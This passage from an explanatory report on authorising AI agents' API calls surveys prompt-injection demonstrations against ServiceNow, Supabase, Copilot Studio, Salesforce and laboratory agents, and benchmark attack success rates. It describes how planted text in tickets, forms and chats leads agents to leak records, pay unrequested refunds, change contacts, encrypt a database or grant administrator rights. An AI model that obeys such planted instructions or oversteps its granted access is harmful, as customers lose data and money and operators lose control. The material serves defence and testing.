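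Siu and colleagues say that their framework covers one agent acting for one authenticated user and does not fully address several agents or several people with different rights. Costello's test had two agents and two people with different rights. Siu and colleagues also describe the framework's properties as ideals that real systems can only approximate.

Code can check what somebody is allowed to do more easily than what they asked for, because companies already store permissions in databases, while requests have to be interpreted. The administrator's request to categorise a ticket surely covered reading it and setting its category, and it may have covered reading similar tickets for comparison. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of "triage these tickets", which states a goal and leaves the model to infer the operations, recipients and time limits. A company that wants code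 to enforce limits on these has to write the limits down.

### What ServiceNow meant by intended

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour he had found was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, a news report from January 2026, also says ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviours were intentional design choices. AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced a product for monitoring ServiceNow agents at the same time, but ServiceNow's confirmation means that AppOmni is not the only source for the facts.

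The reply is reasonable as a description of the product, since ServiceNow did intend agents to discover one another and to run with the rights of whoever invoked them. But that does not mean anyone authorised the copy, because the only person entitled to make it had asked for something else. In practice, the reply leaves the customer responsible for preventing such calls. This is harder to defend because the safer arrangement was not the default. ServiceNow grouped the agents automatically, and according to AppOmni many users did not realise it.

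### A database key exempt from the rules

In July 2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on a test project at Supabase, which provides databases to app developers. Willison summarises it in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, with a Supabase server that gave it database tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. The developer asked to see the latest support tickets. One ticket contained instructions to read a private table of access tokens and write its contents into the ticket's message thread, where the customer who had filed the ticket could see them. The demonstration showed that Cursor could follow these instructions.

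Supabase offers row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each user can read or change. In the demonstration described in Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the customer could create only their own ticket and messages. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The coding assistant connected with the `service_role` key, which bypasses these rules, so it could run any query on any table.

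Here too, the customer asked for the tokens but wasn't entitled to them, and the developer, who had access, had asked only for tickets. Unlike in the ServiceNow test, a suitable narrower role already existed. If Cursor had connected with the human support worker's role, the database would not have returned the tokens, whatever the ticket contained. The ServiceNow administrator's own role covered both tickets, so the builder would have had to give the agents fewer rights than the person running them.

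Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), objected to the idea that MCP "bypasses" row-level security. Supabase wrote that the rules remained fully enforced, although an MCP server might operate with higher privileges, as this one had. General Analysis had written that the `service_role` key bypasses the rules. The two accounts agree that the rules were switched on and that this key was exempt from them.

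Supabase also stated in September 2025 that there had been no reported incident of a customer suffering a data leak through MCP. The demonstration does not contradict this, but a leak could have gone unreported because the attack uses valid queries that a victim might never notice.

Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It acknowledged that both reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice was never to connect an AI agent to production data. A developer can work on a copy of the database instead, but a support agent has to look up real customers' orders. Supabase's read-only mode is more relevant to support agents. Willison points out that it would have closed the route by which the tokens reached the attacker, though he still considered a read-only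 connection enormously risky. A support agent that pays refunds needs some write access, so the shop would have to decide which writes to allow.

### One refund, four possible causes

Suppose the kettle shop finds this line in its log:

`issue_refund(order_id=48213, amount=34.00)`

The shop suspects prompt injection. At least four events could have produced this exact call, and a fix for one may not prevent the others.

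An API call can be unauthorised when text from a third party triggers it and the customer has not requested it. For example, a customer named Ruth wrote to ask how to descale her kettle. A stranger who wanted to cost the shop money had left a comment on the help page, worded as a policy of refunding every kettle mentioned in a ticket, and the agent followed it and issued a refund. Ruth was entitled to request a refund but had not requested one. Stricter identity checks would not prevent this, because Ruth is who she says she is. The shop needs to keep strangers' comments separate from its policies, and it needs a policy check in ordinary code outside the model that refuses any refund the customer has not requested.

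**A customer who lies about her own case.** Ruth asked for a refund on her own order but falsely claimed that the kettle's lid was cracked. She was the right person to make the request, so this is fraud rather than a stranger using someone else's authority. A filter for planted instructions would find none. The shop can ask for a photograph, require the kettle back before it pays, or limit how many damage claims each customer can make.

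If Ruth lies about the delivery date instead, code can check her claim against the shop's records. The same code would stop a customer who openly tells the agent to ignore the 30-day limit. Siu and colleagues call such an instruction direct prompt injection, because it comes from the authenticated user and conflicts with the operator's rules.

A backend can allow an unauthorised call by omitting a check, even when no AI model is involved. For example, a stranger enters another customer's order number in a refund form on a shop's website, and the payment API pays without checking who owns the order. If the API for changing an account's email address omitted the same check, the stranger could take over the customer's account. The fix belongs in the API, and changes to the agent's instructions or training can't replace it.

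An agent can make an old-fashioned flaw like this much more dangerous. In October 2025 Costello found one, which he named BodySnatcher, in ServiceNow's chatbot system, Virtual Agent. Outside services used a secret to connect to Virtual Agent, and AppOmni discovered that certain connections for AI agents used the same one at every ServiceNow customer. The software then used only an email address to match the sender to a ServiceNow account, without requiring a password or a second factor. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could give instructions as that administrator. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the flaw as letting an unauthenticated user do whatever the impersonated user could.

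Costello thought the impersonation posed little risk by itself, because an attacker could send a human support worker a misleading message in someone else's name but could not see the reply. When an AI agent received the messages instead, he was able to create a new account and give it full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before making changes, but the attacker could also provide that, since the software identified them as the administrator.

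The model followed instructions from a person whom the surrounding software had misidentified, so the attack needed no planted text. A defence against prompt injection would not have fixed that fault. The resulting calls were unauthorised because no administrator had asked for them, but the fuller test above would have passed them if it had relied on the identity that ServiceNow's software recorded. Siu and colleagues state that their framework assumes working authentication.

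ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported the flaw, and gave patches to customers who run their own. It changed the secret and removed the powerful agent that Costello had used. AppOmni says these changes fix only one instance of the problem and recommends requiring a second factor whenever software links an outside identity to an account. BodySnatcher was a demonstration, with no known use in an attack. CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow had said publicly it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix, and MITRE's vulnerability record, *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform*, lists none.

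**An unprompted model error.** Ruth asked for a replacement lid, and the agent refunded the whole kettle. No one had planted anything, lied or exploited a missing identity check. The call is unauthorised because nobody asked for a refund, but there is no attacker to keep out. Siu and colleagues would class it as capability misuse, in which an agent uses a tool it is allowed to use for something outside its task. Clearer instructions can help a great deal, as they did in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, where GPT-5.4 stopped writing to outsiders. The shop can also have code ask the customer to confirm a refund before the agent pays it.

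The shop can estimate how often such errors occur by checking a sample of ordinary tickets. That estimate is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed, because an attacker can look for wording that causes the error and reuse it. An accidental error that would be tolerable in one ticket in a thousand may therefore be serious if somebody can cause it at will.

To tell which of the four events occurred, the shop needs, besides the call itself, a record of where the agent's instructions and each argument came from (provenance). It also needs to know how its software identified the customer.

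## What damage the calls can do

An unauthorised call might cost the kettle shop £34 or send a stranger the details of every customer who has written in. The damage depends on what the API does, how many customers one call can reach, and whether the company can undo the result.

| Damage | Tool the attacker needs | Customers one call can reach | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of records | One that reads records, plus a way to get them out | One, or everyone if the tool accepts broad searches | No |
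| Account takeover | One that changes a login address or resets a password | Usually one | It can restore the login, but not reverse what the thief saw or did |
| Movement of money | One that pays refunds or changes where payments go | Usually one | Sometimes, if it can recover the payment |
| Messages in the company's name | One that sends email or posts replies | One, or a whole mailing list | No, it can only send a correction |
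| Corrupted or deleted records | One that edits or deletes records | One, or everyone in the database | Usually, if it has a recent backup |
| New privileges | One that creates users, roles or keys | Everyone whose records the privileges cover | It can remove the privileges, but not reverse their use |

How much data an injected call can reach depends heavily on the tool's design. The kettle shop's `look_up_orders` returns one customer's orders, while a tool that accepts any database query can return everyone's. A narrow tool gives only partial protection, because an agent can call it hundreds of times unless other software stops it.

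### Ranking the kettle shop's tools

This ranking puts reach first, then how hard the damage is to undo, and uses the severity of the harm to settle the rest.

| Rank | Tool | Worst use | Customers one call can reach | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `send_email` | Sends out customers' details, or a fraudulent message | Everyone whose details the agent has already read | No |
| 2 | `change_account_email` | Gives a stranger control of an account | One | Partly |
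| 3 | `issue_refund` | Pays a refund nobody requested | One | Sometimes |
| 4 | `look_up_orders` | Brings a customer's orders into the model's input | One | Nothing to undo unless the data leaves |
| 5 | `read_ticket` | Brings a customer's message and address into the model's input | One | Nothing to undo unless the data leaves |

The top two calls are close in severity. A stranger who controls Ruth's login can lock her out and see whatever her account contains, which may hurt her more than a leaked order record would. But `send_email` can expose many customers' data at once, and the shop can't recall the message. An attacker can also use it to send a phishing email from the shop's genuine address, which would pass the recipient's domain checks.

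Refunds rank lower because `issue_refund` pays only the card used for the order, so a stranger can use it to cost the shop money but can't collect that money. If the tool could pay any bank account, refunds would rank near the top.

The two reading tools do little harm by themselves, but they retrieve data that `send_email` can send to an attacker. `read_ticket` needs only a ticket number, and numbers such as 7715 are easy to guess. An agent following injected instructions could read earlier tickets, collect the addresses in them, and look up each person's orders. Each call would expose one customer's data, and a single email could then send out everything collected.

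### Stolen records and the lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by reading the private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks this kind of theft. The kettle shop's agent has all three, since it looks up orders, reads strangers' tickets and sends email. Most support agents need similar capabilities to do their jobs.

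Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated the full combination in 2025. Microsoft had published a video about a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified replica of that agent, connected to Salesforce instead of the several customer databases the original used. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* adds that the connection was to a Salesforce sandbox, a separate copy for testing. The researchers therefore tested a live product but did not attack McKinsey's own agent or its customers.

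The replica started work whenever anyone emailed it. Zenity first got it to reveal the names of its files and tools. A second email made it send back a file listing the staff responsible for each customer account, and a third made it fetch customer records from Salesforce and email those too. No employee had to click or approve anything.

The reply contained dozens of records, as many as fitted in one email, although Zenity Labs described this as the theft of the company's entire customer database. Emptying a large database would have taken many messages. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) still called Zenity's report sobering, though its author is openly suspicious of overhyped security research.

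Microsoft fixed the flaw on 24 April 2025, two months after Zenity reported it, and paid an $8,000 bounty. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that detects injected text, and Zenity warned that different wording could still get through. It also recommended listing the addresses allowed to trigger an agent. That suits an agent for employees, but a support desk has to accept email from strangers. A support desk would do better to let the agent write only to the customer on the ticket and access only that customer's records.

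Noma Labs' *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that an attacker could exploit without an email tool. Noma, a security company, reported the flaw in July 2025 and published it that September. The planted text arrived through sales rather than support, via Web-to-Lead, a public form that collects enquiries from possible buyers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack began when an employee asked Agentforce to process a new enquiry. The agent did so, but also followed the instructions in the form's description field and searched the customer database for other people's details.

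The agent's reply included an image whose web address contained the stolen data, and requesting the image sent that data to the server at the address. Salesforce restricted such requests to approved domains, but one approved domain had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called this a classic example of the trifecta. The attack also shows why reading an agent's list of tools isn't enough to find every channel through which data can leave.

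Salesforce recovered the domain and began checking the addresses in Agentforce's output against a list of trusted ones. Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of software flaws.

The fix covered web addresses, but agents can also send email. In April 2026 the security company Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, another flaw in Agentforce. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the instructions again arrived through a public sales form, and that the agent returned customer data by email. The agent could read other people's records, and its makers had let text from an unidentified visitor direct it. Salesforce has patched the flaw, according to Security Boulevard. A company can also have an employee approve such emails before the agent sends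 them.

Capsule disclosed ShareLeak, a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, at the same time. Text entered in a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for shared documents and internal websites, could make the agent use its connected actions to send customer data to an attacker's address. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dates from 22 January.

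STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists ShareLeak's CVSS score as 7.5, with a high effect on confidentiality and none on the accuracy or availability of data. These ratings fit a flaw used only for theft. But CVSS does not measure how many customers are affected, so the gap between 7.5 and 9.4 does not indicate which flaw could expose more people.

### Harm without theft

An attacker can cause a harmful refund without the full trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The attack needs only untrusted content that the agent will read and a tool that issues refunds. The attacker can supply the order number, so the agent does not have to reveal private data or send anything except money outside the company. Deleting a record similarly requires only untrusted content and a tool that deletes records.

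Suppose the kettle shop removed `send_email` and had employees send every reply. A stranger's comment could no longer make the agent email out customers' orders, but it could still make the agent refund them. It could also make the agent change Ruth's login address, which would let the stranger log in and read her private details without the agent sending them.

Willison presented the trifecta as a warning about stolen data, and it works well for that, but an agent that lacks one of the elements is not necessarily safe. If the agent has tools that change something, untrusted content and permission to make the change are enough to cause damage.

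In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable describes how it built a test agent in Copilot Studio and got it to book a trip for $0. The agent also leaked payment card data, but the free trip did not depend on that leak. The person chatting with the agent gave the instructions, so this was direct prompt injection, not planted text. The pricing flaw would be the same either way, because the agent could set a price that ordinary code should have calculated.

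### Changed contact details

Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes a test attack on the live version of Salesforce Einstein, an assistant for Salesforce users. The attack changed records instead of stealing them. The planted text arrived in support cases, which Salesforce can create automatically from customers' emails or a public web form.

Salesforce had anticipated indirect injection. Einstein displayed the results of its tool calls directly on the employee's screen, without first passing them to the model, so text in a support case could not immediately steer it. However, the results stayed in the conversation, and the model read them when the employee asked a follow-up question. The attack therefore took effect one step later:

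1. An employee asked Einstein for the open cases, which brought the planted text into the conversation.
2. The employee asked what the first case was about.
3. Einstein followed the planted text, looked up the customers, and changed the contact details of each one.

Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because the employee did nothing careless. However, the attack depended on two ordinary questions and on the company having added an action for updating contacts, which Einstein does not include by default.

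*Prompt Mines* presents the result as data corruption. *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's summary of its August 2025 conference demonstrations, describes a worse version in which the attacker changes every address to one on a server they control. Messages to customers would then go to the attacker, who could read or alter them before passing them on. Both versions use the same API calls and differ only in the new address. A company that kept the old addresses could restore them, but it could not take back messages the attacker had already read.

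Salesforce told Zenity that it already knew of the problem and gave no date for a fix. According to its *Security Advisories*, Salesforce began requiring a person's confirmation on 14 August 2025 before its standard actions updated a customer's contact details. On 25 August it extended this requirement to more actions, including resetting passwords, cancelling orders and adding comments to cases. The advisories give prompt injection as the reason but do not mention Zenity.

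A confirmation step would have given the employee in Zenity's test a chance to stop the changes, but it helps less when the attacker is the one confirming, as in BodySnatcher. Salesforce also left companies to add confirmation steps to the actions they had built themselves.

### A database encrypted through a support ticket

Einstein changed the contacts one at a time, but an agent in a 2026 laboratory demonstration by the security company Trend Micro damaged every customer's record with a single database command. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, published under the company's TrendAI name, describes an agent that ran on a schedule with nobody watching. Its only job was to read new support tickets and set their priority, but it could write to any part of the customer database.

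The researchers submitted a ticket through the ordinary web form. The agent followed the ticket's instructions and encrypted every customer's email address with a passphrase the attacker had chosen. It then set the ticket's priority as usual. Customers could no longer log in or reset their passwords by email, and the company could not send them order updates. Criminals use ransomware to achieve the same effect and demand payment for the key. This attack used the database's own encryption functions, so there was no malicious program for antivirus software to find.

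It took seven versions of the ticket to make the attack work reliably. The final version succeeded with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced all six, but the design flaw does not depend on the model. The agent's job was to set ticket priorities, yet it had permission to rewrite the customer list. With a tool that could change only the priority of the ticket it was reading, the agent could not have reached anyone's email address by following the same instructions.

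The company might be able to recover. TrendAI suggests looking for the passphrase in PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, which the database keeps for crash recovery. That log records changes to the data, not the text of commands, so restoring a backup and replaying the log up to the moment before the attack is more dependable. This requires the company to have kept both the backup and the log. According to TrendAI, managed database services usually keep several days of the log, while a company running its own PostgreSQL server has to switch on archiving itself. Any genuine changes made after the attack would have to be restored separately.

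### Access that outlasts the conversation

An attacker who gains new privileges no longer needs the agent. In Costello's ServiceNow tests, a user who received the administrator's role could have kept using it after the conversation ended. A single call that grants such a role can affect everyone whose records the role covers. The company can remove the role, but it also has to find out what the attacker did with it, including any other accounts they created.

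Stolen credentials cause much the same problem. In another TrendAI laboratory demonstration, as in the Supabase one, a support ticket led an agent to copy login tokens and API keys into a comment that the customer could read. This attack also used a flaw in the database connector, a program that lets an agent query PostgreSQL. The connector was supposed to allow only reads, but it accepted several commands in one request, and one of them could turn that protection off. The agent could therefore write the stolen keys into the ticket.

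A safer connector would accept only one command at a time, and a read-only database account would have blocked the comment even if the connector failed. Docker, whose public library distributed the connector, removed it after TrendAI reported the flaw in January 2026. A company whose keys had leaked would still have to cancel and replace each one, because removing the connector does not stop stolen keys from working.

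The same demonstration shows that a ticket comment can serve as the outside communication in the trifecta. The customer can read the comment, so it can carry data out as well as an email can, but a company might not count it because it stays in the company's own database. In a third laboratory test, TrendAI got an agent that processes passport images to copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's own record, which the agent then displayed for the attacker to check.

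### Demonstrations and known crime

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above. Zenity, Noma and Capsule found flaws in live products, Tenable attacked an agent it had built on a live product, and TrendAI used laboratory systems. All five companies sell security products, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger. But Microsoft, Salesforce and Docker each changed or removed something in response to these reports or to the same risk, which is good reason to believe the flaws were real.

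Known criminal use is much rarer, though an incident at Meta involved 20,225 accounts. STAR Labs' entry for ShareLeak records Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the flaw, and gives an estimated 1.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days. The published accounts of ForcedLeak and PipeLeak describe what researchers achieved and name no company that lost data to criminals.

Some reports make the record of attacks look worse than it is. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, calls Capsule's two discoveries incidents, although its summary describes vulnerabilities found by a security company. Someone counting entries in such a monitor could mistake security research for criminal attacks.

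*Pwn the Enterprise* reports that Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, and CX Today repeats Zenity's warning that they are open to similar attacks. But finding an agent does not show what data it can reach or whether an attack on it would work. Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, argues that the leaked-token scenario is not hypothetical because people had downloaded the faulty connector more than 100,000 times. That figure may count the same developer many times, and the attack also needs an agent that reads strangers' text and a database containing secrets.

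People outside security research also plant text for AI systems to read. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, intended to make AI assistants favour those companies in their recommendations. Biased advice is a different harm from an unauthorised refund or a stolen record, but the finding shows that planting instructions is easy enough for ordinary companies to try. Microsoft notes that free tools help them do it.

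As with the Supabase demonstration, a victim might never notice such a theft. Park points out that it would look like routine work in the company's logs. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

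## How often the attacks work, and what training and filters change

Researchers estimate how often injection works by staging attacks on an agent and counting the successes. Each test case has a legitimate task, some planted text, a forbidden action and a check of the outcome. At the kettle shop, the task could be to refund Ruth, the planted text could be a stranger's comment on the returns page, and the forbidden action could be changing her login address. After the run, a program would check that the shop had refunded order 48213 and that Ruth's address had not changed.

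Checking the records is safer than checking the agent's reply, because an agent can write a cautious answer after making a harmful call. Some outcomes, such as a misleading sentence in an email, are hard to check with code, so many researchers have a second language model, called a judge, read the transcript and decide whether the attack worked.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Task completion is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly. A test needs both figures because an agent that refuses every ticket has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

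### Gaps in the user's request

Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, ran 215 test cases on simulated versions of 24 business products, including Zendesk, Intercom, HubSpot and Salesforce. They describe AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with four simulated environments, as the closest earlier work. Each of their laboratory tests had four steps:

1. An attacking model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the planted text.
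2. Software put the text in a simulated record, such as a support ticket or a customer note.
3. The agent carried out an ordinary request from an honest user and read the record along the way.
4. Haiku, now acting as judge, decided whether the attack had succeeded fully, partly or not at all. After a failure, the attacking model could use the judge's comments to try again, up to five attempts in total.

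Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the eight models tested, with an attack success rate of 32.1%. The rate ranged from 63.7% to 72.6% for the three GPT-5.4 models and from 78.6% to 81.4% for the three Gemini models, and was 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These rates are much higher than a company should expect from a random malicious ticket. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate cases and kept only those where the attack had at least partly worked on Haiku 4.5. They also counted partial successes. They call the rates upper bounds and put more weight on how the models rank, though the selection makes even that ranking somewhat unfair to Haiku.

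The judge, Haiku, probably did not overstate how often the attacks did harm. GPT-5.4 judged 178 of the attempts again and agreed with Haiku on 92% of them. Where they disagreed, GPT-5.4 was usually the one that found harm.

The successful attacks used details that the user's request had left open:

- **Links.** The user asked for a summary, and the agent copied an attacker's link into it. Software can remove links from the text before the agent summarises it, or show the full address.
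- **Recipients.** The user asked for a reply without saying where to send it, and the agent took the address from the planted text. Software should take the recipient from the original message.
- **Wording.** The agent wrote to the right person but included words that the attacker had supplied. Software should clean text from a ticket before it goes into an outgoing message.

In a smaller test on Haiku 4.5, with up to three attempts per case, the link attacks worked in 90% of cases, the wording attacks in 82% and the recipient attacks in 45%. The recipient attacks most resemble the unauthorised calls at the kettle shop. A link attack needs no forbidden API call, because the agent only reads records and writes a summary, as the user asked. Link attacks make up 92 of the 215 cases, so the headline rates partly measure attacks that don't need an unauthorised call.

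Two other kinds of attack succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time on all eight models. In one, the user asked the agent to update only a ticket's description, and the planted text contained an instruction to change another field too. In the other, the user ruled out a particular tool, and the planted text contained an instruction to use it. These attacks probably failed because the planted instructions contradicted the user's explicit limits, whereas planted text can add to an open request without contradicting it.

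A company can use this result by stating in the agent's instructions what each kind of task may change. The kettle shop could write that a refund never involves changing account details. This takes little work, but the limits in the test named the exact field or tool under attack. A company may not think of every field or tool that an attacker could target.

Dingeto and Leeney also give results by product for the six GPT and Gemini models. Attacks worked in 12% to 38% of the eight Intercom cases, 22% to 56% of the nine HubSpot cases, and 50% to 100% of the four Salesforce cases. These are too few cases to rank the products. The breakdown also doesn't fit the overall rate of 81.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Even if every attack through the unlisted products had worked, the overall rate would be only about 77%.

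A separate set of 50 cases tested attacks that crossed from one product to another, such as text in a ticket that leads an agent to send an email. Haiku 4.5 made the change the attacker wanted in 34 cases.

### The channel the text arrives through

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a real agent, OpenClaw, on a server with working email, chat and web access. They controlled all the accounts, so no outsider was at risk. The agent also had a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. In 169 cases, they planted text instructing the agent to, for example, forward a summary of private email, turn off a firewall or transfer money. A judge model read each transcript, and where an attack should have left a trace, the researchers also checked sent messages, transactions and settings.

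They ran the cases with five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

| Channel | Cases | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Documents on the server | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public web posts | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| All channels | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% |

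Group chat was so dangerous because OpenClaw gave the model every group member's messages in the role reserved for the user, while email and other tool results had a separate role. A stranger in the group could therefore instruct the agent as if they were its owner. Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate, and 15 of the 18 successful attacks on it came through group chat. The fix belongs in OpenClaw's software, which should record who wrote each message and accept instructions only from people authorised to give them.

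Email is the closest of these channels to a support inbox, and its rate ranged from 2% for Opus 4.6 to 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex. But some support agents receive the customer's message in the user role. These agents are more like the group chat, because the role label does not limit customers to their own orders.

### Customers who deceive the agent

Two other benchmarks test how the agent handles customers who lie to it directly. The results measure resistance to fraud and persuasion, not indirect injection, because nobody plants text for the agent to find.

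*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shop whose agent had 33 tools and a written policy. A second model played a customer who wanted something the policy forbade, told a plausible story and changed tactics when the agent resisted. For example, one customer wanted a gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The failure rate was 28% for Claude Opus 4.8, 34% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 36% for GPT-5.6-SOL and 48% for Mistral Large 3, the highest of the six models tested.

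This failure rate includes more than successful attacks, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues also counted a failure when the agent refused the forbidden request but did not reach the correct final state. In some cases, the customer eventually accepted a permitted alternative, and an agent that was still too suspicious to provide it failed the test.

The customer's tactics made a large difference. Failure rates fell to between 12% and 29% when the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared tactics, and rose to between 42% and 66% when the customer instead began with an unrelated honest request. The longer conversation does not seem to explain this rise, since two models failed in 57% of conversations with the honest request but in 40% of conversations of similar length without it. Showing the agent the full policy again before the attack did not help either of the two models on which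 this was tested.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four agents in a simulated bank with 107 fraudulent callers. The agents stayed secure in between 49.5% (gpt-oss-120b) and 64.5% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) of the tasks. They did worst with callers moving money for criminals, and none handled more than two of those nine cases safely. In nine other cases, records or the caller's messages contained text resembling instructions, and each agent handled six to eight of those safely.

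Some failures happened because the agent didn't find the right rule. Gemini 3.6 Flash was secure in 64.5% of tasks when the software gave it the relevant policy documents, but in only 51% when it had to search all 698 documents itself. Pai and Xian call their results preliminary. They ran each task once and relied on a judge model alone for grading. They also included no honest customers, so an agent could have scored higher by being too cautious.

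### What developers report about newer models

Developers have since replaced many of these models, and Anthropic's own tests show considerable improvement. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

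Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, a document dated 1 September 2026 that describes the model and its safety tests, calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5.

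The Opus 5.5 card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists text pasted into user messages among the things developers may need to handle differently than they did with Opus 5. A company whose software pastes tickets into the user's message should therefore test how the new model handles them before switching.

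Cheaper models matter here because a support desk may handle thousands of tickets a day. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a fast model for repetitive work. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, did badly in AgentRedBench, so a company still using it has good reason to test the new model.

A good result on one injection test doesn't mean a model has improved on all of them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. Both could be right, since Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests. The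 analysis also describes comparable declines for GPT-5.5, based on OpenAI's documentation.

The most useful figures for GPT and Gemini models come from outside tests. In LivePI, attacks worked 27.2% of the time on GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so neither figure describes their latest models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

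### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 vary widely with the channel, the tools and the surrounding software, so no single figure describes the model. VentureBeat, drawing on Anthropic's system card, reported a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% for a single attempt when the model controlled a computer screen. In LivePI, the rate for the same model was 2% for email and 100% for group chat.

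The tests also differ in how many chances the attacker gets and in what counts as a failure by the agent:

| Test | What the agent faces | Attempts per case | What counts against the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRedBench | Planted text | Up to 5 | Full or partial success for the attacker |
| LivePI | Planted text and strangers' chat messages | 1 | The attacker achieves the goal |
| TACT-Bench | A deceptive customer | 1 conversation | A forbidden action, or missing the correct final state |
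| FraudBench | A deceptive caller | 1 conversation | Breaking any requirement set for that case |

An average also depends on the mix of cases. Group chat made up 9% of LivePI's cases, and the overall rates would have been far higher if it had made up half. An agent with a 30% rate in LivePI is therefore not necessarily safer than one with a 60% rate in AgentRedBench. Comparisons within one test are much more reliable, because every model gets the same cases under the same rules.

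The kettle shop can't determine from any of these rates how often its own agent would fail. It would have to test the agent with its own instructions and five tools, planting text in every channel the agent reads. It would also have to run legitimate tickets to measure task completion. The shop should run these tests on a copy of its systems and repeat them whenever it changes the model.

### Training models to rank instructions

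In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then anything in a tool result. Training examples teach the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. A related method, StruQ, also changes the input format so that instructions and data arrive in separate channels.

The effect of this training is hard to isolate. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is a real gain on the same test, but the models differ in many ways. Dingeto and Leeney attribute the gap of 47 percentage points between Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 to training rather than size. Their view is supported by the GPT-5.4 family, in which the smallest model was the most resistant. But they chose the cases because attacks had worked on Haiku, which probably exaggerates the gap between Haiku and Sonnet.

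Training a model to rank instructions helps most when two of them conflict. If the shop's instructions forbid changes to account details during a refund, a trained model has a clear reason to ignore a comment that asks for one. If they don't mention account details, the comment doesn't conflict with them, and the model may treat it as helpful information. This fits the pattern in AgentRedBench, where attacks worked when the instructions didn't cover the requested action and failed when they explicitly ruled it out.

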